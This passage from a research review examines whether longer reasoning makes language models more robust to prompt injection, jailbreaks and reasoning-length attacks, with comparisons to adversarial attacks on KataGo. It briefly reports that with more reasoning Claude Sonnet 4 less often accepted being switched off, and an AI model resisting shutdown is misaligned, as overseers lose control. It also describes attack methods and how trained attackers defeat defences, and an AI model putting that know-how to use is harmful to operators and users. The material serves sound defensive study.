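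Anthropic does not explain the increase. Thinking may have made Opus 4.8 better at carrying out the injected instructions, as in the arithmetic task where the attacker wanted seven times the correct answer. Or the testers may have developed their attacks against models with thinking turned on, which would favour the attacker in that setting, but Anthropic does not report whether they did.

The choice of model made a larger difference than thinking. With thinking on, the attack success rate in coding fell from 7.03 percent for Opus 4.8 to 0.56 percent for Opus 5, a factor of more than 12. Thinking never raised or lowered a model's rate by more than a factor of 2.7. In the browser, 29.7 percent of attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic tested only with thinking on, nearly as many as against Opus 4.8. These results fit the hypothesis that the benefit of reasoning depends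 on what a model learned in training.

Anthropic also tested models from several companies, all using extended reasoning, on 1,130 attacks that had worked on many different models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0 percent chance of success against Opus 5, 20.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable GPT-5.6 model, and 43.9 percent against GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards, so this difference does not favour Anthropic's models. Attack success rates evidently vary widely even among models that use extended reasoning.

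With thinking on, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in about 0.5 percent of attempts in the computer-use test, but all of the successes came from one scenario, where the attacker succeeded in about 15 of 200 attempts, or 7.5 percent. Without thinking, the attacker succeeded about 11 times, also in a single scenario. An agent deployed only on tasks like that one would be far less secure than the average suggests, and thinking did not help.

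Separate safeguards had a more consistent effect. In the browser, Anthropic combined a detector for injected instructions with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. This lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5 to 0.08 percent with thinking on and from 17.8 to 0.08 percent with it off. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded with thinking on or off.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. It also reports that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow certain malicious instructions.

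OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gives less information on this point. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, its only section on prompt injection gives a robustness score against known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services.

### Independent tests with reasoning off and on

Tests by other researchers also give mixed results. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen-Flash model with thinking on and off in four kinds of office and banking task. Thinking made the attacks more successful in nearly every case. With one simple kind of injection, the success rate rose from 33 to 66 percent on banking tasks and from 47 to 71 percent on Slack messaging tasks. The paper attributes this to better reasoning, which helps a model complete complex injected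 tasks but doesn't help it detect them.

That explanation would be easier to check if researchers recorded separately how often the model adopts the injected goal and how often it then completes the task. If thinking raised only the completion rate, the model would be no easier to persuade, but more attacks would still succeed. An operator whose model is too weak to complete an injected bank transfer can't rely on that weakness for long, because the next model will probably be more capable.

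*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much of the variation in the outcomes of injection attacks is already fixed when the agent reads the injected text. This share is 1 if repeated runs from the same point always end the same way. Switching on thinking lowered it by 0.24 (uncertainty range 0.09 to 0.46). Changing only the settings that control randomness in the model's output had almost no effect, so the drop comes from the thinking.

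An agent that reasons is more likely than one that doesn't to follow an injection in one run and resist the same text in the next. A tester therefore learns less from one run per scenario, and an attacker has more to gain from sending the same text again. Noticing the injection did not reliably lead the agent to resist it. The agent discussed the injection early in its reasoning in most runs where it complied, and in nearly half of those where it resisted.

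### Different levels of effort

Many recent models offer several levels of reasoning effort rather than just on or off. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that jailbreaks against OpenAI's open gpt-oss models succeeded about as often at high effort as at low.

*Climbing the Hill* (2026) made the most recent comparison, using GPT-5.6 Terra, a less capable relative of Sol. The attacker was a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections, first against GPT-5-nano, then Luna and finally Terra. The researchers then froze the attacker and ran it against Terra at low, medium and high reasoning effort on AgentDyn, a benchmark of agent tasks, and AgentDojo, a benchmark the attacker had not trained on.

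| Tasks | Attempts allowed | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, all tasks | 1 | 19.4% | 18.3% | 17.6% |
| AgentDyn, all tasks | 10 | 48.4% | 45.0% | 43.6% |
| AgentDyn, GitHub tasks | 1 | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.4% |
| AgentDyn, shopping tasks | 1 | 9.4% | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AgentDojo, Slack tasks | 1 | 63.1% | 57.1% | 51.4% |
| AgentDojo, Slack tasks | 10 | 95.2% | 91.4% | 91.4% |

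Overall, attacks succeeded slightly less often at higher reasoning effort on both benchmarks. On AgentDyn, raising effort from low to high prevented about one in eleven of the attacks that would have succeeded on the first attempt. It made no consistent difference on the GitHub tasks. On the Slack tasks, the success rate for a single attempt fell more, but attackers given ten attempts still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

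Some tasks are evidently much easier to attack than others. If each attempt at high effort had the same 17.6 percent chance of success on every task, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 86 percent of the time. The actual figure is 43.6 percent, so the successes must be concentrated in part of the benchmark. On those tasks, the model is far less likely to resist an attack than it is on average, as in the one computer-use scenario where attacks on Opus 5 succeeded.

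The researchers did not retrain the attacker for each level of effort. In Go, Tseng and colleagues showed how much success a retrained attacker can regain against a defence that stops the old one. An attacker trained against Terra at high effort might therefore remove some or all of the small advantage in the table.

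## Weak points that reasoning itself adds to a language model

An operator can set a reasoning level, but the amount of reasoning a model does also depends on the text it reads. An attacker who has written some of that text can try to make the model reason less, or reason about the wrong thing. Longer reasoning also produces more intermediate text, which might contain a secret or set off an action. On some tasks, longer reasoning makes the answers worse even when nobody is attacking.

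### Cutting the reasoning short

A reasoning model stops reasoning when it generates the marker that ends its chain of thought, and everything in its context influences when that happens. Zaremba and colleagues tested an attack that exploits this, which they call "Think Less". They took a prompt that their human testers had found to make a model reason less, and combined it with a many-shot attack of 64 examples, enough to mislead the models when they reasoned very little. They compared this combination with an ordinary many-shot attack.

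The shortened version worked better than the ordinary one, by a large margin on o1-mini and a much smaller one on o1-preview. The token counts explain most of this difference, because the prompt cut o1-mini's reasoning far more than o1-preview's, but they don't explain why it had so little effect on o1-preview's reasoning. The team tried only one such prompt and acknowledges that another might work on o1-preview.

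This attack raises a doubt about their other results, which compare attack success at different levels of reasoning. If the other attacks also shortened the reasoning, an operator who asked for more might not get it. The team checked and found that in most cases the attacks barely changed the amount of reasoning, and some increased it, including the soft-token attack with limited token size.

Zaremba and colleagues point out that an operator can see a shortened chain of thought in the token count, and they suggest a monitor that flags unusually short ones, though they did not test it. Suppose the monitor flags the 1 percent of ordinary requests with the shortest chains of thought, and 100 of every million requests are attacks that all fall below the threshold. It would raise about 10,100 alarms per million requests, of which one in a hundred would be real. That is too many for people to review,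 but software could rerun all the flagged requests with more reasoning for about 1 percent more computation. Choosing the threshold is harder, because easy questions need little reasoning, so the threshold has to depend on the task, and an attacker could try to stay just above it.

Another defence is a budget floor, a minimum amount of reasoning before the model may answer. The budget forcing that Wu and colleagues used sets both a floor and a ceiling. Higher budgets helped most of their models against prompt injection, but none of the attacks tried to end the reasoning early. A floor also guarantees only a minimum number of tokens, so a model that has already accepted the attacker's answer could use the remaining tokens to repeat it.

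Asking a model for more reasoning does not guarantee a minimum amount. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, requested three maximum amounts of reasoning from four models and recorded their average token use.

| Model | Maximum of 1,024 | Maximum of 4,096 | Maximum of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
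| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

An eightfold increase in the requested maximum number of reasoning tokens lengthened Claude's reasoning by about 40 percent and that of the other models by less than 10 percent. The maximum was not a reliable limit either, since 79 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 52 percent of Qwen3's exceeded the lowest one. Kraishan sent every request through one intermediary service, which converts the maximum into an effort level for OpenAI's models, so the service may have caused some of these results. An operator who relies on longer reasoning for security needs to log the tokens actually used.

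### Reasoning about the wrong problem

Zaremba and colleagues also found a problem with unusually long reasoning. Among attacked requests at the same reasoning setting, they compared the 5 percent on which the model reasoned longest with those that received a median amount of reasoning. Attacks succeeded more often on the longest 5 percent at every setting except the lowest. The team calls this "nerd sniping" and believes the model was caught in unproductive loops.

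Longer reasoning can still help on average. Suppose that on 95 of every 100 attacked requests, a higher setting lowers the attack's success rate from 20 to 5 percent. On the other five, the model gets stuck in a loop, and the higher setting raises the success rate from 30 to 40 percent. The overall rate still falls from 20.5 to about 6.8 percent. But if an attacker learned to cause loops in half of all requests, the rate at the higher setting would be 22.5 percent, which is above the original 20.5 percent at the lower setting.

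The finding does not show that long reasoning caused the failures. A model may reason for longer because the request is hard or the attack is confusing, and either could also make the attack more likely to succeed. Experiments without an attacker suggest that difficulty matters when comparing short and long reasoning. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), models answered correctly more than 80 percent of the time when their reasoning was shorter than 256 tokens, and less than 30 percent of the time when it exceeded 1,024. That comparison mixes easy and hard questions. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead split repeated answers to the same question at the median reasoning length. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half. But the longer half is a much less extreme group than the top 5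 percent, and loops may occur only in that top 5 percent.

Attackers may be able to cause such loops on purpose. The automated attacker that Zaremba and colleagues used sometimes made the model spend its reasoning on matters unrelated to the policy it was supposed to apply.

Other attacks aim to raise the operator's bill without changing the answer. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the attacks that prolong reasoning into hidden triggers planted during training, material inserted into what the model retrieves, and inputs that keep it from stopping normally. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) studied the kind that uses retrieved material, adding unnecessary tasks to documents that a model consults while answering a question. The table gives some of their results, including two on general questions (FreshQA), questions about a supplied passage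 (SQuAD) and murder mysteries.

| Model | Task | Reasoning tokens, normal | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 91% | 95% |
| o1 | SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | FreshQA | 560 | 3,610 | 84% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | SQuAD | 150 | 2,940 | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 | SQuAD | 140 | 2,870 | 97% | 98% |
| Claude 3.7 | Murder mysteries | 670 | 1,810 | 80% | 66% |

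In most cases the user would notice only a slower answer, and the same was true of coding agents. When the researchers put the extra work into an instruction file that the agent loads, reasoning rose 4.3-fold in OpenAI's Codex, 2.8-fold in Anthropic's Claude Code and 12.7-fold in OpenCode, an open-source agent. All three still passed every test of the finished code. The extra reasoning mostly makes answers slower and more expensive, but a model that reaches its output limit may return an incomplete answer or none.

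Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. GPT-5 and the older o3-mini both normally use about 560 tokens, but under attack on FreshQA, GPT-5 used 3,610 and o3-mini used 2,180. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900 tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

### What happens when an operator limits the waste

Some of the planted material was generic, and some fitted the subject of the page. The researchers first tried three commercial and open-source detectors of malicious prompts. None flagged the attack, because the planted material contained nothing forbidden. They then had another model filter the retrieved text for relevance or paraphrase it.

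| Defence | Tokens, generic material | Tokens, fitted material |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 3,030 | 450 |
| Paraphrasing | 250 | 820 |

The model used about 540 tokens without an attack and 3,710 with the generic attack and no defence. Filtering stopped the fitted attack but hardly affected the generic one, while paraphrasing greatly reduced the extra tokens from both. The defences may also have made the answers worse, since the model got every answer wrong when filtering was used against the generic attack. The other accuracy figures are too erratic to interpret, as the undefended model scored 60 percent without an attack and 100 percent with one.

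The most obvious defence is a cap on reasoning tokens. On ordinary questions, a cap may barely reduce accuracy. According to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), when models like o1 answer correctly, they reach the right answer in their first attempt at a solution more than 92 percent of the time, while later attempts use about 40 percent of the tokens. The paper also reports that ThoughtTerminator, a method for ending reasoning early, removes 76 to 98 percent of the unnecessary tokens with little loss of accuracy. These results come from tests without an attacker.

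A cap on reasoning limits how much compute an attack can use up, but it can also make the answer worse. If the model has used its allowance on the planted problem, it must answer the user's question after hardly any reasoning about it, which is what the "Think Less" attack tries to cause. An operator could instead stop the run, remove the suspicious material and start again, although this requires finding the material.

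Kumar and colleagues propose setting the allowance from the user's question alone, because the attacker does not write that part of the input. They also propose monitoring the chain of thought, where the planted problem would be easy to see. They tested neither proposal, and they note that a model under pressure may write reasoning that is harder to follow. If the provider hides the reasoning from its customers, only the provider can run such a monitor, although customers can usually still see the token count.

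### Harmful steps in the reasoning

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally hide the full chain of thought, but anyone who runs an open model can read its reasoning, and some commercial services show it too. Wu and colleagues tested how visible reasoning changes the effect of longer reasoning. They used the same 12 open models, attacks and token budgets as in their tests of final answers, but counted a model as failing if its chain of thought contained what the attacker wanted, even if its final answer was safe.

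The models became less robust as their reasoning budget grew. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason resisted about 90 percent of prompt injection attacks with a budget of 100 tokens, but fewer than 20 percent with 16,000. Its resistance to prompt extraction fell by roughly 60 percent. Across the models, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percent.

Their explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each token has at least a probability p of being a harmful step, whatever came before it. The probability that none of L tokens is harmful is then at most (1 − p)^L, so the probability of at least one harmful step is at least

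1 − (1 − p)^L

The table shows this minimum for three values of p.

| Risk per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |

The risk per token does not stay constant. A failure rate of 10 percent after 100 tokens corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per token. At that rate, the Qwen model would have failed on practically every injection by 16,000 tokens. If it still resisted nearly 20 percent, its average risk over the longer chain was only about 1 in 10,000 per token. Either the model is most likely to write down the harmful content early, while it goes over the prompt, or some prompts are much riskier than others. The formula explains why exposure grows with length, but measurements on short chains would predict the risk on long ones poorly.

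The scoring method also partly explains why failures rose with chain length. Harmful content in the first 100 tokens is still there after 16,000, so lengthening a chain can only add failures. The experiment's contribution is to show how large the increase is.

Wu and colleagues note that the practical effect of the increase depends on the attack. In the injection test, the attacker usually wants to change the model's answer or action, and gains little if the chain of thought answers the planted question but the reply leaves that answer out. Prompt extraction is more serious because a secret has leaked as soon as the attacker can read it, and a model can easily write down a passcode while checking whether it may reveal it. Harmful requests are also a serious case, since the reasoning may contain dangerous instructions that the final answer leaves out.

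### Hidden reasoning and tools

Hiding the chain of thought stops an attacker from reading it directly, but it doesn't stop the model from taking harmful actions while it reasons. Some models can search the web, run code or call other software before they give a final answer. An attacker can benefit from a harmful action without seeing the reasoning.

To test this, Wu and colleagues used 750 examples in which malicious content tries to trigger a particular tool call. The open models they tested could not call tools while reasoning, so the prompt gave them a format for writing tool calls in the chain of thought. The models resisted fewer attacks as the reasoning budget grew. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning resisted every attack at 100 tokens and about 87 percent at 8,000.

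The researchers call this a proof of concept. A model has little room to call a tool in 100 tokens, so its perfect score there may reflect a lack of opportunity. A model trained to use tools might also behave differently from one that has only read about them in its prompt. The decline still points to a real difference between thoughts and actions. A model can reconsider a mistaken thought later, but it cannot take back an email it has sent, so extra reasoning protects against such a mistake only if it comes before the tool call.

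A system that checks each action before carrying it out, like the action classifier in Anthropic's browser tests, addresses this directly.

Determined attackers can also extract a model's hidden reasoning. Wu and colleagues cite a competition run by the security company Gray Swan in which participants tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their chains of thought. Both models did so at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts, or more than once in every 800. That is rare enough to put off a casual user, but it gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

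Hiding the reasoning keeps secrets in the chain of thought away from most attackers, but it also prevents the operator from seeing that a model has spent thousands of tokens on a problem that an attacker planted.

### Worse answers with nobody attacking

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) presents tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In the simplest, the model must count the items mentioned in a prompt. The correct answer is always two (an apple and an orange, for example), but the prompt also contains irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of computer code.

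The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the natural version, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by reasoning length. The controlled version is better evidence that length causes the errors, because in the natural one a model may have reasoned longer after becoming confused.

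| Task | Version | Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, irrelevant mathematics | Controlled | Claude Opus 4 | nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| Counting, irrelevant code | Controlled | Claude Opus 4 | nearly 100% | about 80% |
| Counting, five mathematical distractions | Natural | DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 30% |

DeepSeek-R1's steep decline did not appear in the controlled version, so confusion may account for much of it. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on the mathematical distractions and improved with more reasoning on the code. But when the researchers worded a trivial question like a famous paradox, o3 tended to apply the paradox's complicated solution. Adding distractions made it more accurate, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

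Long reasoning also led some models away from a sensible first guess. When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits, it first gave the most weight to hours of study, the best predictor in the data. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Adding 8 or 16 examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this, because the examples gave the model evidence against a plausible but wrong idea, which reasoning without new evidence could not do.

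*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a similar failure on factual questions. After brief reasoning, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b declined to answer one question because it was uncertain. With more reasoning, it turned a tentative guess at a date into a confident answer. Wrong answers also appeared earlier and more often in longer chains of reasoning, frequently with invented supporting details.

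These are selected failures. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, and they acknowledge that most of their tasks are artificial. But the irrelevant text in the counting tasks contained no instructions, so a detector that looks for malicious commands would have nothing to flag. Such text might be enough for an attacker who only wants a wrong answer.

The team also gave the models multiple-choice questions about safety. With more reasoning, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72 to 76 percent for o3. Most of the other safety tests showed flat or noisy trends. Such answers are weak evidence of how a model would act, but the result is a reason to run safety tests at several reasoning lengths.

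Newer work finds less harm from extra reasoning, but no reliable benefit on questions of judgement. Kraishan gave seven models 30 management decisions in two versions that differed only in a detail that should not matter, such as an arbitrary number. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the difference between a model's answers to the two versions, and reasoning models did no better than similar models without reasoning. However, the reasoning chains were short, with GPT-5.1 never averaging more than 225 tokens on any question, so thousands of tokens might still help. A one-line instruction to restate every number before answering reduced the influence of arbitrary numbers on all five questions that tested for it, though with so few questions this could be chance (p = 0.057).

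### Repeated answers and better training

Hägele and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the 2025 study, asked what kind of errors longer reasoning brings. They separate a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to give the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the scatter between repeated answers. One study defines a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, software tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 answers per question.

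The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their errors that came from scatter (their "incoherence"). This is partly because hard questions take longer, but the pattern also held between shorter and longer answers to the same question. Asking for more reasoning, however, raised accuracy and slightly lowered incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning is therefore more often a sign of trouble when a model runs long by itself than when an operator requests it.

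Scattered errors are easier to correct. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They did not test this against attacks, but if an attack succeeds in 30 percent of independent runs, a majority vote among five runs should lower its success rate to about 16 percent. If it succeeds in 70 percent of runs, the vote should raise the rate to about 84 percent. Voting therefore helps only when the model already resists the attack more than half the time. It is also hard to use for actions, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again.

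Training can change how the length of a model's reasoning affects its accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) compared ways of training a model that answers questions about sound. An untrained version got much worse as it reasoned for longer, and a version trained by standard reinforcement learning showed no clear gain. When the training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning steps, longer reasoning raised accuracy to a peak of 76.5 percent. With a further penalty for unnecessary reasoning, accuracy peaked at 77.1 percent with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason for thousands of tokens.

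## Why the Go results and the language-model results differ

Even with more search, KataGo still loses many games to a well-trained adversary, while more reasoning often stops attacks on language models. Tseng and colleagues would have expected the opposite. They chose Go because it seemed a favourable setting for robustness: KataGo far outplays humans, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a program does not have to become weaker in ordinary play to resist attacks. Language models have none of these advantages. But the two groups of experiments also tested robustness differently, which could explain much of the contrast.

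### How the experiments compare

| | KataGo and the cyclic attack | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What extra compute can check against | Exact rules and a final score, often many moves away | A rule in the prompt or, for harmful requests, only what the model learned in training |
| Attacked input | Rings that self-play gives little reason to explore | Mostly ordinary text, sometimes altered images or soft tokens |
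| Attacker's effort | 2,223 GPU-days for the original adversary, and 293 to 1,155 more for each retrained version | Usually fixed prompts, or at most 25 attempts |
| Range of compute | 4,096 to 10 million visits (about 2,400-fold) | 100 to 16,000 tokens in the tests on open models (160-fold) |
| Baseline | A copy of the network with fixed search | Usually none |

The rules of Go are a perfect check, but they help the search only once it reaches the capture. In the arithmetic tests that Zaremba and colleagues ran, the prompt included a rule to ignore the text between two markers. That check was less exact, but the model could apply it without searching ahead. On harmful requests, where the prompt contained no rule, extra reasoning often made little difference.

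Without a baseline, it is hard to tell whether extra reasoning helps against the attack specifically or improves the model's performance in general. The image tests do have a baseline, because the researchers ran them on both altered and unaltered pictures.

### Training data and the value of extra compute

Images also gave one of the weakest results for longer reasoning. Attacks on o1 using pictures altered to mislead Google's Bard succeeded 46 percent of the time, and 39 percent at the highest level of reasoning. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) as an explanation. Under this hypothesis, extra compute adds more robustness the closer the components of an attacked input are to the model's training data.

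One proposed explanation is that extra compute protects a model by helping it follow a rule, such as "ignore the text in this image". To apply the rule, the model must first represent the input well enough to follow instructions about it. A model trained on attacked images and on following instructions may be able to combine the two, even if it never saw them together. Without that training, it has no reliable representation of the input to reason about. Models that are already robust should therefore gain most from extra compute, which has been called a rich-get-richer effect.

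In one example, three models described an altered picture of an American coot, a black water bird, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to name the animal or object from each description alone. The least robust model described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" with or without extended reasoning. The most robust model described a black bird, possibly a duck. Claude named the wrong bird from that description with little reasoning and the right one with more.

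The three models are versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. They differ in how much adversarial training, or training on attacked images, they received. LLaVA-v1.5 received none. FARE-LLaVA received a light version, which retrained only the part that processes the image. Delta2-LLaVA was trained on attacked images throughout, with larger alterations to the images.

In one experiment, an image contained text meant to make the model insult the user, and an attacker with full access to the model adjusted the pixels to make the insult more likely. The researchers added a rule against following text in the image and wrote the beginning of the model's answer so that it already followed the rule. They measured resistance by how unlikely the insult remained, so a higher score meant more resistance. After 100 adjustments, adding both raised Delta2's score from 13.5 to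 21.2 and FARE's from 7.5 to 9.3, but did not protect LLaVA, which had no adversarial training and whose score fell from 6.4 to 2.9. The rule had little effect without the prepared beginning.

In the next experiment, the attacker tried to make the model misname an object's shape, colour or texture. The researchers increased compute by repeating a sentence in the prompt and counted how many adjustments the attacker needed. The pixel limit is the most the attacker could change a pixel's colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

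| Model | Pixel limit | No rule | Stated once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 64 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 64 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | 64 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA | 16 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| FARE | 16 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |

Delta2 gained far more than the others, as the hypothesis predicts. With the lower pixel limit, the attacker never succeeded against it within 100 adjustments. But most of its gain came from stating the rule once, and the further increase could be due to chance. The repeated sentence also described the object correctly, and the rule told the model to trust that sentence over the image, so the repetition is a poor substitute for reasoning. McDonald and colleagues also point to FARE, which gained more adjustments when they lowered the pixel limit from 64 to 16. But its proportional gain was about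 the same, at 37 percent with the higher limit and 45 percent with the lower one.

A third experiment is closer to the tests on o1. It used the Bard images and compared answers given immediately with answers given after up to 500 tokens of reasoning.

| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
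| FARE | Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2 | Heavy | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |

The two models with adversarial training gained about as much from reasoning on altered images as on unaltered ones. The other three gained about half as much or less. Two of those three are much larger, so size alone does not produce the benefit.

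The evidence is weaker than it looks because there were only 200 images. With reasoning, LLaVA got 13 more altered images right and FARE got 19 more, a difference of six images. A gain counted as real only if chance would produce it less than 1 percent of the time, and LLaVA's, at 4 percent, missed that threshold. How the gains compare also depends on the scale. Qwen gained half as many percentage points on altered images as on unaltered ones, but in Elo points, the scale used for KataGo, it gained about 67 on altered images and 78 on unaltered ones.

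McDonald and colleagues also tested a true reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 built on OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b, with budgets of up to thousands of tokens. Longer reasoning made it significantly more robust only after they had retrained the part that processes images. This is the most direct support for the hypothesis, but a more robust model does not always gain more from longer reasoning. When they used smaller alterations in the retraining, the model became more accurate on attacked images while using almost no reasoning, and more reasoning then added little. They suggest that training had already supplied most of what extra reasoning could have added.

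### The hypothesis applied to KataGo

The hypothesis can also be tested outside images with KataGo, because its developers trained it on the cyclic attack. If it holds for KataGo, each doubling of search should help the defended networks more than it helped the undefended June 2022 network. The defended networks did not consistently gain more against their strongest attackers. The June 2022 network gained about 40 Elo points per doubling, and the defended ones gained between 30 and 70. The two smallest of those gains were for the most heavily trained networks.

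Networks that had trained on an attack, however, needed very little search to defend against it. The original adversary won 97 percent of its games against the June 2022 network at 4,096 visits, but none at only 32 visits against the May 2023 network, which had trained on the attack.

The last of Tseng and colleagues' nine training rounds also resembles McDonald and colleagues' exception. In it, the network's win rate against the adversary it was training on rose from 49 to 74 percent at 8 visits but stayed at around 97 percent at 300 visits. By the Elo formula, the gain per doubling of search fell from about 115 points to about 80. Training had improved the network's play at low search, so additional search helped less.

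The hypothesis therefore fits Go as long as the attack stays the same, but a retrained attacker can search for positions that the network has not learned to evaluate. The pixel limit in McDonald and colleagues' experiments prevents this by keeping every attacked image close to the original, but Go and text have no such limit.

There is also no agreed way to measure how far an input is from the training data, except for images. To a person, the oblong ring that beat the May 2024 network looks much like earlier rings, but the network lost 75 percent of the games against it. If we call a position distant because the network misjudges it, no result could disprove the hypothesis. To test it, researchers would need to measure the distance before they know the result, for example by comparing the network's internal response to a new ring with its responses to rings from training.

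The soft-token results for language models fit this explanation. Enough soft tokens with unlimited values, which lie far from anything in training, beat the model nearly every time, while longer reasoning helped against tokens limited to a normal size. Anthropic's comparisons with thinking off and on do not show a rich-get-richer effect. Claude Opus 5 was the most robust of the three models in the computer-use test, and Claude Sonnet 5 in the browser test, but thinking did not measurably help either model in the test where it was most robust. Attack success rates against them were already so low that a gain would have been hard to detect.

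### Trained attackers against language models

One explanation for the difference is that language models have faced weaker attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attackers that adapted to each one, including optimisation programs, language models trained by reinforcement learning, and more than 500 people in an online competition. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them. The study shows that testing with fixed attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is, but it did not test longer reasoning, because the defences relied on other methods, such as special prompts and training on known attacks.

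Training an attacker also helps against models that reason. *Learning to Inject* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that writes prompt injections. The attacker succeeded in 11.5 percent of attempts against GPT-5-nano, compared with 1.6 percent for the best prewritten attack. It succeeded in 58 percent of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6 percent for the best prewritten attack.

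How the attacker is trained matters as much as whether it is trained. *Climbing the Hill* used two existing methods to train attackers directly against GPT-5.6 Terra, and neither attacker ever succeeded. An attacker that never succeeds gets no signal about what to improve, just as a random Go network learns little from losing every game to KataGo. The paper used the same remedy as Wang and colleagues, training the attacker against a series of increasingly strong victims. This attacker, a small model with 4 billion parameters, then broke 45 percent of the test cases within ten attempts. Without GPT-5.6 Luna, the middle victim in the series, it broke 1.6 percent. A success rate of zero may therefore mean only that the attacker had no successes to learn from during training.

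The attack also carried over to six models that the attacker had never trained against. Without further training, it broke 47.3 percent of cases within ten attempts against GPT-6 Luna and 35.5 percent against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Further training raised the Muse Spark figure to 82.3 percent. The cyclic adversary transferred much less well to other Go programs until a person learned the strategy and played it.

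*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained on a much larger scale, using about as much computation as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. The attacker practises against a varied population of defenders while they learn to resist it. It can change one tool result or a small set of files, and it can try its attack on the defender before submitting it. It found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and it found more than human testers did. It also did better with more compute for each attack. Both sides may therefore gain from inference-time compute in language-model tests, whereas the cyclic adversary in Go did not benefit from more than 600 visits.

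OpenAI used this attacker to train GPT-5.6, which it calls its most robust model against prompt injection so far. The much smaller attacker in *Climbing the Hill* still broke 45 percent of cases against a GPT-5.6 model. The defended KataGo networks similarly held up against the attackers they had trained on but lost to new ones.

But testing with a stronger attacker mainly shows that attacks succeed more often than earlier tests suggested, and reasoning could still lower the success rate. In *Climbing the Hill*, reasoning lowered it only slightly, with Terra gaining about 20 Elo points between low and high effort. In *Strong but Brittle*, the two strongest jailbreak methods succeeded more than 85 percent of the time at every effort level.

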